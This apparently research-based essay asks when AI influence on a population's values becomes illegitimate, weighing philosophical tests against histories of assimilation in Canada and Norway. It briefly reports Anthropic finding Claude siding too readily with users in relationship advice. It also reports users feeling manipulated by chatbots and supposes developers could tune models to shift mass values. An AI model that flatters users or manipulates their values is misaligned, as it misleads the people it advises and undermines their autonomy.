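# When gradual AI influence on a population's values becomes illegitimate cultural engineering

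## What it means to reshape a population's values

Cultural engineering is the deliberate or foreseeable shaping of a population's shared values by an actor with power over that population. The actor has usually been a state, and schools have been one of its main tools. In many French schools of the late nineteenth century, a teacher who caught a pupil speaking a home language such as Occitan or Breton made the pupil carry a token until another pupil did the same, and punished whoever held it at the end of the day. By contrast, nobody punishes a person for ignoring a chatbot's moral advice. But if someone asks for such advice every week for twenty years, on questions such as whether to report a colleague or how much a grown child owes an ailing parent, that person's sense of what matters may have moved after a thousand or so conversations. If hundreds of millions of others have consulted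 the same few systems, theirs may have moved the same way.

The example of the pupil is historical, but the chatbot user is still hypothetical. ChatGPT, the most widely used chatbot, opened to the public only in November 2022, so nobody has yet received such advice for twenty years.

### The terms

Values are what people hold important across situations, such as honesty, obedience to parents, or the freedom to choose one's own work. An opinion concerns a single issue. Someone can change their mind about a speed limit without giving more or less weight to safety or liberty, so evidence that something changes opinions is not by itself evidence that it changes values. Norms are the rules that members of a group expect one another to follow, and they depend on approval and disapproval. People often keep a norm they privately dislike, so a group's norms can differ from its members' values. Culture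 is the language, values, norms and practices that a group passes on to its children.

A state campaign is a sustained government effort to change a population's language, religion or identity. Some campaigns force a minority to take on the majority's language, religion or way of life, which is called forced assimilation. The wider term, cultural engineering, does not imply wrongdoing. Prussia built its primary schools partly to teach loyalty to the king, and most modern states use schools, flags and anthems to give their citizens something in common. The word "foreseeable" in the definition matters for AI because a company may be able to predict that its product will change people's values even if it has no wish to change them.

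Coercion means using force, penalties or threats to change what people do or profess. Turkey in the 1920s and 1930s is a clear case, because the authorities fined merchants for each word of Kurdish they spoke. Thailand's treatment of its Chinese immigrants is less clear. The government granted citizenship only to those who renounced loyalty to China, learned Thai, changed their names and sent their children to Thai schools. Nobody had to apply, but remaining a non-citizen had serious disadvantages, and people can reasonably disagree about whether such conditions are a penalty or the terms of an offer.

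Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgment. The person usually cannot see this happening, so self-reports are an unreliable measure of it. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a poll of American adults about chatbots, in which 22% of users said they had felt manipulated. The true share could be higher, because successful manipulation goes unnoticed, or lower, because people may use the word for advice that only annoyed them.

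A change in a population's values is legitimate if it is brought about in an acceptable way, whatever one thinks of the resulting values. People often confuse whether a change came about acceptably with whether its outcome is good. If an army flogged a population into treating its neighbours kindly, the change would be illegitimate despite its good outcome. If a free people adopted a harsh attitude to foreigners after a debate in which everyone was heard, the change would be legitimate, but that would not make the attitude any better.

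### What a language model is, and where its defaults come from

A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, using a procedure that adjusts billions of internal numbers so that its predictions better match the real text. After this stage the model will continue a sermon or a string of insults with equal ease. To make it behave as an assistant, developers then have people or another model judge which of several answers is better, and adjust the numbers to make answers of the preferred kind more likely. This training shapes the tone the model takes, and the considerations it raises or leaves out, when nobody has asked for anything in particular. The term "default values" refers to these regularities in the answers and leaves open whether a model holds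 values in any richer sense.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes one such adjustment. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had found that Claude agreed too readily with users in a quarter of conversations about relationships, often taking the user's side against a partner it had never heard from. Its staff identified the ways users push back against unwelcome advice and built artificial training scenarios around them. Claude wrote two responses to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well each one fitted the company's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, agreed too readily in relationship advice half as often as Opus 4.6, and the rate also fell in other areas of advice. Anthropic says it cannot credit the whole drop to the new training because many things change between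 models.

Most people would call that an improvement. It also shows how few people it takes to change the advice that many receive. A small group of employees decided that the system should side with its users less often, and from then on everyone who asked the new model about a quarrel with a husband or a sister got advice shaped by that decision. No ministry of education could change every classroom at once like that. A developer could use the same procedure to make a model more deferential to authority or more individualist.

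### How many people use these systems, and for what

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, counted 1.2 billion weekly users across its products in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published at the end of September. The company had reported 900 million in late February, according to CTV News. These are the company's own counts, and they include people who use its programming tools and may ask only about code.

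Surveys give a better idea of reach within one country, though they disagree. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults conducted in February 2026, found that about half used chatbots and about a quarter did so daily. TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) gives the exact share of users as 49%, up from 33% two years earlier, though Pew had changed its question in the meantime, so the size of the rise is approximate. Three months later, Rainie and Anderson put the share who had used a language model in the past week at 65%. Differences in wording and sampling probably account for much of this 16-point gap, which is large for three months. It is safe to say that between half and two thirds of American adults use these tools. Gottfried and colleagues also found that 57% of adults under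 50 used ChatGPT, against 28% of those aged 50 and over.

Most of this use, such as looking things up or getting through work, has little obvious connection to values. But 10% of adults in the Pew survey used chatbots for emotional support. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from the Imagining the Digital Future Center, reported that 27% of American adults used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, a broader category. Of that group, 53%, or about one American adult in seven, turned to it for advice on difficult situations with other people. In Britain, the Oxford Internet Institute found in 2026 that 31% of regular users talked through problems with a language model or asked it for help with decisions.

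Anthropic sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026, kept one per user, and classed about 6% of the remaining 639,000 as requests for personal guidance, meaning questions about what the person should do. Health, work, relationships and money made up 76% of these requests. Ethics, spirituality, law, parenting and personal development made up the rest. So people seldom ask Claude an openly moral question. But whether to leave a marriage or move away from one's parents is also a question about values, however it is classified. If only one in a hundred of OpenAI's weekly users asked one such question a week, that would be 12 million questions a week.

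How much weight people give the answers is harder to establish. In the Oxford survey, 38% trusted language models at least somewhat for advice on personal relationships, and on most topics people still trusted experts, friends and family more. But in polling by the Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, more than half of the adults who had taken personal or relationship advice from AI found it more helpful than their friends or family, according to Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users* (2026). The poll result covers only people who had chosen to ask AI, and they may well be the people whose friends were less helpful. Transcripts cannot settle the matter because, as Anthropic concedes, they do not show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom the person would otherwise have asked.

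### How researchers measure a change in values

Researchers usually measure changes in a population's values by asking the same questions over many years. The World Values Survey has done this since 1981 in dozens of countries. In one question, respondents choose which qualities are especially important for children to learn at home, from a list that includes obedience and independence. If fewer people choose obedience in each round, individuals may have changed their minds, or older people may have died and been replaced by younger people with different values. Only a panel study, in which researchers return to the same individuals, can distinguish these explanations directly. Over several decades, generational replacement can transform a society's values even when hardly any adult's values have changed, which is one reason states have taken such an interest in schools.

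A worse weakness of surveys, in the cases that matter most here, is that people give the approved answer when a government penalises any other, so the survey measures obedience. Researchers therefore also look at behaviour, often at the names parents give their children. Civil and church registers record names from long before anyone ran a survey, and a name is free and can indicate which group the parents want the child to belong to. A minority that still chooses its own names after decades of pressure has probably kept its attachment to the group. The measure fails where officials refuse to register certain names, and parents follow fashion as well as conviction when they choose a name.

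Changes in language use are easier to count than to interpret as changes in values. Speakers of Occitan fell from 39% of the French population in 1860 to 7% in 1993. This was an enormous cultural change, but the figures don't show how many families came to think less of Occitan and how many gave it up because their children would need French to find work. People can even come to value a practice more because they have lost it.

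Experiments measure change over much shorter periods. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people in Hong Kong rated how immoral certain acts were, from one to nine, before and after talking to a chatbot. Ratings of individual acts are closer to opinions than to values as defined above, despite the paper's title.

Researchers compare results measured on different scales by converting them into effect sizes. The most common is d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread around their average. By an old convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The same change can give different values of d, depending on the standard deviation in the denominator. In one part of the Hong Kong experiment, the average rating fell from 7.49 to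 7.10, a drop of 0.39 points on a nine-point scale. Dividing by the standard deviation of the starting ratings, 0.756, gives a d of 0.52. Teng and colleagues report 0.735 for the same change. Formulas for repeated ratings by the same people often use a different denominator. Neither number is wrong, but a reader who sees only 0.735 will imagine a drop larger than 0.39 points.

### Why a small average shift can matter

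An effect conventionally considered small can change a great deal when it reaches a whole population. Suppose attitudes on some question follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and everyone above a certain threshold supports a position. If 45% support it at first, the average attitude is about 0.13 standard deviations below that threshold. If everyone then moves 0.13 standard deviations toward support, the share rises to 50% and the losing side is now tied.

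In general, if p is the share that supports the position at first and d is the shift, then

new share = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + d)

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a bell curve lying below x standard deviations from its middle, and Φ⁻¹ runs the same calculation backwards. For a 10% minority, Φ⁻¹(0.10) is −1.28. A shift of 0.2 makes it −1.08, which corresponds to about 14%.

| Support at the start | After a shift of 0.05 | After 0.13 | After 0.2 | After 0.5 |
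|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 1.4% | 1.7% | 3.4% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 12.5% | 14.0% | 21.7% |
| 45% | 47.0% | 50.2% | 53.0% | 64.6% |

When the views in a population follow a bell curve and the whole curve shifts, views held by about half of people gain the most percentage points, but fringe views grow the most in proportion. A shift of 0.2 standard deviations raises a 10% minority to about 14% and a 1% minority to about 1.7%.

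This assumes that everyone moves in the same direction and that the shift lasts. If half the population moved 0.2 one way and half moved 0.2 the other, support that began at 45% would end at 45%. If only half the population used chatbots and the other half didn't move, the users would have to move about 0.25 to bring total support to 50%. And if each nudge wore off before the next one came, they would never add up.

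If they do add up, though, to a total of 0.13 standard deviations spread evenly over twenty years, each year's share is 0.0065, which would lift support from 45% to just under 45.3%. The difference between two surveys of 5,000 people each has a standard error of about 0.02 standard deviations, three times the yearly change, so nobody would notice the change by comparing one year's survey with the next. Over the full twenty years it would be unmistakable, but so much else would have happened that researchers would struggle to say how much of it the chatbots had caused.

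The calculation of a shift in values is the same whether people move toward cruelty or kindness, and whether a ministry ordered the change or people talked themselves into it. Any judgment of legitimacy has to rest on those differences, so tests of legitimacy concern how the change came about, such as whether those affected had a say or whether anyone punished them for refusing. Whether the new values are good or bad is a separate question from whether the way of reaching them was acceptable.

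## Philosophical tests of legitimate value change

In *Negotiating Nationalism*, the Canadian philosopher Wayne Norman asked what governments may legitimately do to shape their citizens' national identity. He calls such shaping "national engineering". The term, like "cultural engineering", covers foreseeable effects as well as intended ones. A public broadcaster that carries the same news and football to every province may therefore be doing national engineering, even if nobody there thinks of it that way.

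In *Politics in the Vernacular*, Kymlicka (2001) reports Norman's complaint that philosophers of nationalism took nation states as given and argued about whether a world of them was a good thing, without examining the methods that had created them. Kymlicka agreed, and thought that political theorists still had no consistent account of which methods a liberal democracy may use. There is still no agreed account. Philosophers have instead proposed several tests, some about a single person's judgment and others about how a state treats the groups inside it, and two of these tests can lead to opposite conclusions about the same campaign.

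### Who directs the change

Nora Ammann, who works on AI alignment, holds that the legitimacy of a change in people's values depends largely on how much they direct it and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. She illustrates this with three people who all come to love jazz. Because the outcome is the same, any moral difference between the cases must lie in how it came about.

Daniel finds jazz dull and dozes off at a concert a friend has taken him to. But he suspects he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts, until he loves the music as his friend does. He could have given up on any evening. His reasons are puzzling, because he cannot have acted out of a love of jazz he did not yet have. Ammann borrows an answer from the philosopher Agnes Callard, who calls such reasons proleptic, meaning that they rest on a value the person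 has only partly grasped.

Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love the music. She may have gone to the first meetings freely, but after that the cult's methods weaken the judgment she would need to leave.

Finley had no view about jazz until a recommender system, the software that picks what a video site shows next, started offering videos about it. A few weeks later, Finley was reading books on jazz and going to concerts. Ammann finds this case unclear. Finley had no inkling of the music's value beforehand and did not set out to discover it. The company built the system to make money, and such systems can encourage compulsive viewing, which makes it harder to notice what is happening and stop. But nobody drugged or threatened Finley, who could have closed the app, and plenty of innocent tastes begin by accident, such as through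 an older sister's record collection. Daniel both directed the change and could correct it, while Elsa could do neither. Finley directed very little but kept some power to correct, and it is unclear from the account how much of one makes up for a lack of the other.

Ammann's test is attractive because people who disagree about which values are good can still use it. She accepts that it would therefore be illegitimate to press a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, however welcome the result, unless people had some way to back out.

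Ammann's account is harder to apply to children. A five-year-old directs almost nothing about her own upbringing and cannot leave it, yet few people object when parents teach her to be honest. A legitimate upbringing could be defined as one that leaves the child able to revise her values later, but the test would then no longer concern who directed the change. Ammann names parenting and education as cases on which her account still needs testing. States have run much of their campaigns to change values through schools, so the account is least developed for a setting that is central to the history of those campaigns.

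### Preferences about preferences

People also have preferences about their own preferences, which *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) calls meta-preferences. For example, a man with racist reflexes may wish to be rid of them. The paper adds the preference-change preference, which concerns how the change happens. The same man might gladly lose his reflexes by making friends at work but object to losing them through subliminal messages.

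Franklin and colleagues use these two ideas to separate permissible preference change from manipulation. Roughly, a change is permissible if it serves the person's own goals and comes about by a method they would accept, and manipulative if it bypasses their capacity for reflective choice. Different people can therefore set different terms. A novice may welcome a monastery's control over her sleep, food and company, which most people would find intolerable. The paper is a call for research, though, and does not draw an exact line. It also defines preferences much more broadly than values, to include any liking or disliking, even a taste in songs.

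Judging a value change by people's meta-preferences is a weak test over a long campaign, because the campaign can change the meta-preferences too. Suppose a school teaches a boy to be ashamed of the language his family speaks at home. By fifteen he wants to forget it, and if he does, he gets what he wanted. His meta-preference and his new preference agree because the same teachers produced both.

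### Manipulation

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum gave an influential definition of manipulation in 2019. Graff quotes it in *The Right to One's Own Reasons* (2025) as "imposing a hidden or covert influence on another person's decision-making", where the manipulator intends the influence to be hidden. The definition identifies a real wrong. Someone who knows that a salesman is trying to persuade her can discount what he says, but if she does not know, she has no chance to resist and will take the decision for her own.

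Graff objects that much online influence has nobody behind it with the right intention. In his example, a social network repeatedly shows Alice photographs of her friends at parties until she feels dissatisfied with her quiet evenings. It then shows her an advertisement for concert tickets, and she buys some. The algorithm had learned that people like Alice click on such advertisements after seeing such photographs. But philosophers dispute whether a company can have intentions of its own, and its public statements are too carefully managed to be good evidence of them. Perhaps no employee foresaw what would happen to Alice, and it is even more controversial to say that the algorithm intended it.

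Dropping the intention requirement altogether would go too far. If Alice's friend Brandon had happened to invite her to the concert at the same low moment, her decision would have been no more rational, but nobody would call Brandon a manipulator. Jessica Pepp and her co-authors suggest a middle position, on which an influence is manipulative only if it occurred partly because it tends to affect people that way. This is true of the advertisement but not of Brandon's message. Graff thinks this view is broadly right but hard to apply, since often no one can explain a neural network's output. He proposes that influence is wrongful, other things being equal, if it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and the influencer could have refrained, which would put a company at fault in the way a negligent driver is.

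This approach seems better for slow changes in values because it covers harm that someone foresaw, or should have foreseen, but did not want. But many sermons and advertisements carry some predictable risk to someone's autonomy, and Graff doubts that anyone can state exact conditions that distinguish the wrongful cases. The original definition also misses much of what states have done openly. The French teacher who hung a token on a child for speaking Breton, for example, acted intentionally but did not hide what he was doing.

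### Publicity

In 1795 Immanuel Kant proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is incompatible with being made public. John Rawls made publicity a condition of a just society. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he wanted citizens to be able to know the principles that govern their institutions, the justification for those principles, and how the institutions shape citizens' characters and aims. He thought that if the institutions are just, none of this needs to be hidden.

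The argument for the test is that secrecy is often a sign of missing consent. If a ministry designs a curriculum to make a minority's children look down on their grandparents, and doesn't dare tell the families, it presumably expects them to refuse. The test is also easy to apply, since it only requires comparing what officials wrote to each other with what they told the public.

Not everyone accepts the principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) recounts that the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought an act could be right if done secretly and wrong if done openly. For example, a few well-judged lies might do good, but if everyone believed that lying was sometimes permissible, the general aversion to it would weaken. He concluded that this doctrine should itself be kept fairly secret. The entry adds a simpler counterexample of its own. A police raid on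 the mafia would fail if its date were announced, but that does not make the raid unjust.

One can answer that the police could publish a general rule allowing surprise raids and withhold only the date. But then the result depends on how the policy is worded. A government can easily announce that it teaches every child the national language, but it would find it harder to announce that it does so in order that nobody will speak the other language in fifty years, even though the lessons may be identical.

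A worse difficulty is that the test is easier for the powerful to pass. Kant seems to have had an ideally rational public in mind, but in his examples a plan fails the test when real opponents, once they hear of it, could defeat it. By that reasoning, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, the stronger a despot is, the more he can safely announce. Turkey's fines for speaking Kurdish depended on merchants knowing about them. Kant did describe his test as purely negative, meaning that a policy that fails it is wrong, but passing shows only that a policy meets one of the conditions for being right.

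### Adaptive preferences

The fox in the fable cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster gave the name "adaptive preferences" to wants that people lose or acquire this way, by unknowingly adjusting to what they can get. He asked why anyone should measure a society by how well it satisfies people's wants if lack of opportunity has already shaped those wants. He contrasted the fox with someone who deliberately trains herself to want what is within reach, as a Stoic might, and called that "character planning". One way to tell an adaptive preference from something the person has learned is to restore the missing option. If the fox wants the grapes again once it can reach them, its indifference came from being unable to reach them.

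This accounts for the way a ban can change what people want without persuading anybody, which the other tests tend to miss. For example, a government might close the schools and newspapers that use a minority language, and thirty years later officials could truthfully report that few parents are asking for such schools. Franklin and colleagues cite a related argument by the philosopher Ben Colburn that when people are unaware of the process that formed their preferences, they cannot correctly understand why they have them, and this undermines their autonomy.

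However, adjusting to circumstances is often sensible. An Occitan-speaking mother who raised her children in French because the jobs were in French may have understood her situation well. An outsider who calls her preference adaptive overrules her judgment in the name of her autonomy. Restoring the option of raising them in Occitan would show what she really wanted only if everything that option had lost, including jobs in Occitan, could be restored too.

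### What a state may promote

Many liberals have held that the state should be neutral between ways of life, because citizens disagree deeply about religion and how to live, and the state spends everyone's money and demands everyone's obedience. On a strict version of this view, the answer to Norman's question is that governments may do nothing to shape national identity.

Kymlicka replies that no state is neutral in this way. A state can do without an official church, but it has to run its courts and schools in some language and close its offices on some days, and it usually chooses the majority's language and holidays. Berk (2022) shows in *State of Nationalism (SoN)*, a survey of the ethics of nationalism, that several other philosophers, including Charles Taylor, have reached the same conclusion. If every state promotes a culture, the question is which ways of doing so are legitimate.

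Kymlicka sets limits on how a liberal state may build a nation. The state may give its institutions the majority's language, symbols and holidays, but it may not force the majority's identity on people who do not share it. They remain free to speak, publish and celebrate as they like, and to campaign for a different official language or for secession. People of any ancestry can join the nation, and they need only learn its language and take part in common institutions. They keep their surname, religion and customs. The state must also let national minorities keep their own governing institutions and build nations themselves, using the same tools under the same limits. So Quebec may promote French, provided it lets the Aboriginal peoples within Quebec protect and build their own institutions.

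These limits separate cases that a general rule against coercion would treat alike. Thailand required Chinese immigrants to learn Thai before it would naturalise them, and most liberal states have a similar language requirement. But Thailand also made them change their names, which goes beyond what Kymlicka allows.

But language and identity are not as separate as his argument requires. The law compels children to attend school, and ten years of lessons in the majority's language, with the majority's history, do much to give a child the majority's identity. Taylor tries to address this by distinguishing fundamental rights, which no government may breach for the sake of a culture's survival, from privileges, which it may restrict. According to Berk, Taylor defended Quebec's laws on the language of shop signs because he thought they took only privileges from English speakers. But governments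 will probably classify whatever they want to restrict as a privilege. A minority that is not liberal may also ask why liberal principles should set the limits. Kymlicka replies that liberals should consider such objections, which does not commit them to accepting them.

Joseph Raz rejected neutrality for a different reason. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) he defended perfectionism, the view that a government may treat some ways of living as better than others and help its citizens to live good lives. He valued autonomy as highly as the neutralists did, but he thought it valuable only when people use it to pursue something worthwhile. For that they need good options. For example, nobody can become an orchestral violinist in a country without orchestras. If the state does nothing, valuable options may die out for lack of money or participants, and people will be less free. Because force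 and manipulation invade autonomy, Raz wanted governments to rely mainly on gentler means such as subsidies and education.

An obvious worry about perfectionism is that officials may be sincere but wrong. Many of those who took children away from minority families believed they were offering them a better life. Raz himself allowed that people might be justified in assimilating a minority whose way of life did not support autonomy, though he warned that tearing people out of their communities can leave them unable to live well anywhere. Perfectionism also makes it harder to separate how a change came about from whether it was good. If a state is entitled to promote a new way of life partly because that life is good, then judging whether the change is legitimate requires judging the values themselves, which the old and new populations disagree about.

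### The problem of later approval

When people approve of a campaign that changed their values or their grandparents' values, their approval is evidence that the campaign worked, but only weak evidence that it was acceptable. People judge a successful campaign by the values it gave them, so they will usually approve of it. They would have approved just as warmly if a rival government had won and instilled the opposite values with equal success.

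A made-up example shows how weak later approval is as evidence that a campaign was acceptable. Suppose that 90% of people would approve afterwards of a campaign conducted acceptably, and 85% of one conducted unacceptably. One person's approval then raises the odds that the campaign was acceptable by a factor of 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06. One person's disapproval raises the odds that it was unacceptable by a factor of 0.15/0.10, or 1.5. Disapproval is stronger evidence because those running the campaign had every opportunity to prevent it. Asking a million people and multiplying the factors would not fix the problem, since they all learned their opinions from the same schools and their answers are not independent.

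Ernest Renan's definition of a nation has this problem. In a lecture in March 1882, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nationalism*, he called a nation's existence "an everyday plebiscite", meaning that it rests on shared memories and on present consent to live together. Later that month France made primary schooling compulsory, so the state began to teach the children whose consent the nation would later depend on.

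The British philosopher Bernard Williams (2005) addressed this difficulty in *In the Beginning Was the Deed*. He held that a state must offer a justification of its power to everyone it claims authority over. Under what he called the critical theory principle, their acceptance does not count if the coercive power being justified produced it. He thought the principle sound but saw that it was hard to decide what counts as "produced by". Nearly everyone's values come from an upbringing they did not choose. The people who hated the campaign at the start had got their values from parents and priests, who also had power over them. So the problem shows that later approval cannot justify a campaign by itself, not that such approval is worthless or that the earlier population was right.

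Williams had already offered a repair in 2002, which Aytac (2022) discusses in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*. If people learn that they accept something only because somebody's power made them accept it, they have no reason to go on accepting it. Suppose villagers believe the landlords ought to rule because the priests told them so, and then discover that the landlords appoint the priests. The villagers now need an independent reason to trust the priests, and without one, the justification is circular.

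This repair distinguishes fairly well between different results of the same campaign. A woman who learns that the state forced her grandmother into school at gunpoint will not give up reading, because she has reasons to value it that don't depend on trusting the state. She may, however, stop feeling that her grandmother's language is fit only for peasants. But the same schools trained the mind she reflects with, and if the campaign was thorough, they taught her a flattering version of its history. The word "sole" also makes the test easy to pass, since people can nearly always find some further reason for what they already believe.

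Aytac raises a different objection, that the principle can condemn a state for dominating people it does not dominate. Citizens may approve of their government because its power over another group flatters their self-image. That power has helped to produce their approval, but nobody has coerced them, and Aytac regards their mistake as bias. He is probably right, but this makes little difference to judging a state campaign, because a proud majority's approval was never good evidence that the minority was treated acceptably.

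Other versions of the test change who is asked, or when. Asking people in advance avoids judging a change by the values it produced, but it lets people block any change that conflicts with their existing values, as a slaveholding society would have blocked abolition. It also leaves out children, who are often the main target of the influence. Asking people who have lived both ways seems fairer, but those who sacrificed a lot in giving up a language have a motive to believe it was worthwhile. Some researchers would compare the outcome with the values people would have had without the influence, which requires a model of how values develop in its absence.

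The most promising repair is to keep the old option open and see whether the approval lasts. If parents can send their children to a good school in the old language, and for decades few of them do, their choice is some evidence that they approve of the change. The government has to offer this option during the campaign, while the language still has enough speakers to be worth choosing, because a century later would be too late.

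### From the tests to seven questions

If a population's later approval cannot show whether a change in its values was legitimate, we have to examine how the campaign was conducted. Nobody can directly observe whether a population's judgment was free, but a historian can find out whether there was a vote or a fine. Each of the seven questions below replaces part of a philosophical test with something a historian can check.

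*Did those affected have a say?* This test comes from Ammann's emphasis on self-direction and Williams's demand that a state justify its power to each person under it. People must have their say before or during the change, because approval in a later vote may itself be a product of the change.

One test is whether people were punished for refusing the change. It comes mainly from Kymlicka's rule against imposing an identity by force. The result also affects how to interpret other evidence, since acceptance reveals little about people who would have been punished for refusing.

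The publicity test requires that the aim be declared, and so does any account that defines manipulation as hidden influence. Under such an account, the method must be declared too. For example, a government may announce that it wants a united nation without disclosing what it has told its textbook writers.

*Were children removed from their parents' influence?* Adults can judge a campaign by the values they already hold. A child who goes home every evening at least hears her parents' views too. But a child in a distant boarding school has only her instructors to tell her whether they can be trusted, which is the circularity Williams described. Indoctrination through compulsory schooling depends on threats, and Aytac gives the forcible removal of children from their homes as an example.

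One test is whether the old practice was banned or a new one was added. The difference bears on both Elster's and Raz's concerns, because a ban removes an option while an addition creates one. A child who learns French at school and keeps speaking Breton can later prefer either. People may still face strong pressure to drop the old practice when no law requires it, so the answer is sometimes a matter of degree.

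Another test is whether one group changed another's values or a people changed its own. It draws on Kymlicka's demand that minorities have the same powers as majorities. When a people acts on itself, those who choose the policy also bear its burdens. But the answer depends on where one draws the boundary of the people. Occitan-speaking men could vote in French elections, and Paris regarded them as French, so a minister could have said in good faith that the nation was teaching itself.

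One test is whether the change could be stopped or reversed. Ammann requires that people be able to correct the course of a change, and nobody can carry out Elster's test of restoring a lost option if the change can't be undone.

The views differ over which answers are decisive.

| View | Questions that decide the matter |
|---|---|
| Self-direction (Ammann) | Whether people had a say, and whether they could stop or reverse the change |
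| Manipulation (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum) | Whether the aim and the method were declared |
| Publicity (Kant, Rawls) | Whether the aim was declared; a "no" condemns, but a "yes" does not clear |
| Adaptive preferences (Elster) | Whether the old practice was banned, and whether people could return to it |
| Limits on nation-building (Kymlicka) | Whether refusal was punished, and whether one group acted on another |
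| Perfectionism (Raz) | None alone, since much depends on whether the life promoted is good; punishment and bans count heavily against |
| Later approval (Williams) | Whether refusal was punished, and whether children were removed |

Adding up the answers into a score would be a mistake. Suppose a parliament openly debates and passes a law fining members of a minority for speaking their language in shops. The law's aim is public, the minority voted in the elections and lost, and a later parliament could repeal the law. On Kymlicka's view the law is still illegitimate, because it punishes refusal and one group is acting on another, and no amount of openness makes up for that.

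The questions are also better at detecting force than pleasant influence. An influence that pleased people, punished nobody and left every old practice legal would pass most of them, even if it slowly led a whole population to stop thinking for itself. Only the questions about whether people have a say in the change and whether they can stop or reverse it would be likely to raise doubts, and people who enjoy a change seldom ask for a say in it or a way to stop or reverse it.

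## Case histories of campaigns judged coercive

Canada, Norway and Russia have each condemned a campaign that an earlier government ran against a language, a religion or a way of life. China is still running one and defends it. The four campaigns differ greatly in severity. Soviet police shot priests, while a teacher in northern Norway might only have held up a picture to explain a word instead of translating it into Sámi.

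### Canada's residential schools

When Canada became a country in 1867, churches were already running a few boarding schools for Aboriginal (First Nations, Métis and Inuit) children. In 1883 the federal government decided to build three large ones in the west. The prime minister, Sir John A. Macdonald, told the House of Commons that children who went to school on the reserve lived with their parents, so they learned to read and write but still thought as their parents did. *Honouring the Truth, Reconciling for the Future* (2015), the report of the official inquiry by the Truth and Reconciliation Commission of Canada, found that the government also wanted to be rid of its treaty obligations and to control Aboriginal land. One official remarked that tribes were unlikely to make serious trouble while the government had their children.

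Few parents enrolled their children voluntarily, and the three new schools had 27 pupils between them in 1884. The government introduced compulsion in stages. Regulations of 1894 left attendance voluntary in principle, but a justice of the peace or an Indian agent, the government's local official, could send a child to a boarding school if he thought the parents unfit or unwilling to provide an education. If the child ran away, staff could get a warrant to force their way into the family's house. Even parents who had enrolled a child willingly could not withdraw the child without the department's approval, though the department had no legal authority for this rule. In 1920 Parliament gave the government power to compel any First Nations child to attend.

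The government never used this power on everyone. In 1944–45, about 31% of school-aged Aboriginal children were in residential schools and somewhat fewer were in day schools. Around 42% of First Nations children had no school to go to. At least 150,000 children attended residential schools over the life of the system.

Officials ordered the schools to suppress Aboriginal languages, and most principals complied. Former students remembered staff cropping their hair, strapping them or making them eat soap for speaking their own language. One man said he had lost his language within a year. John Kistabish came home from a school in Quebec speaking French but no Algonquin. His parents spoke no French, so he could not tell them about the abuse he had experienced there. Outside the schools, amendments to the Indian Act banned the Potlatch, a ceremony of the Pacific coast, and the Thirst Dance of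 the Prairies.

The schools also taught very badly. In 1937 the government paid $180 a year for each pupil, less than a third of what the Manitoba School for the Deaf spent. Pupils often worked half the day to keep the schools running, and between 1940 and 1960 about 41% of first graders each year did not move up to second grade. The commission counted 3,201 reported deaths, which must be an undercount because the government had destroyed many of the records. In the early 1940s children in these schools died at nearly five times the rate of other Canadian children.

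Neglect on this scale would be a scandal in any boarding school, whatever its purpose. It makes the Canadian case easy to condemn, but it also makes it harder to judge from this case whether the purpose itself was legitimate. A well-funded system with the same purpose and healthy children would have been a clearer test.

There is unusually direct evidence of what the people affected thought. A First Nations man could give up his legal status as an Indian in return for a share of his band's land. Only 250 people had done so by 1920, not counting women who lost their status by marrying. That year, Parliament let the government remove people's status against their will. In 1957 a principal in Saskatchewan wrote that his school could never have a student council because Indians opposed the department's policy to the extent that they understood it.

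From the 1950s the Canadian government moved Indigenous pupils into ordinary public schools, mainly because residential schooling for all of them would have cost too much. In 1970 parents in Alberta occupied the Blue Quills residential school, and after 17 days the minister agreed to hand it over to a First Nations council. The last federally supported residences closed in the late 1990s. By then former students had begun a public campaign that led to a compensation settlement, which also set up the Truth and Reconciliation Commission.

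In 2015 the commission called the policy "cultural genocide", which it defined as the destruction of the structures and practices that let a group continue as a group. The Genocide Convention does not include the term. The commission based its finding on the schools and also on the seizure of land, the removal of chiefs and the bans on ceremonies. It concluded that the policy had failed, because the peoples it was meant to absorb still exist. It also recorded exceptions among the schools, such as one at Churchill, in northern Manitoba, whose former students remembered speaking their own language freely outside class in the 1960s and having teachers who treated them as equals. These students had also left home to go to school, so much of the harm elsewhere must have come from what the staff did after the children arrived.

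### Norway's policy towards the Sámi and Kven

Norway tried for about as long to replace the languages of its Sámi and Kven minorities, but worked mostly through instructions to teachers, budgets and property rules. The Sámi are the indigenous people of northern Scandinavia. The Kven descend from Finnish speakers, many of them farmers, who settled in northern Norway in growing numbers from the eighteenth century. Until about 1850, state policy was fairly favorable to both groups. Missionaries had used Sámi since the early eighteenth century, and in 1826 the Storting, Norway's parliament, voted to set up a college mainly for Sámi-speaking teachers.

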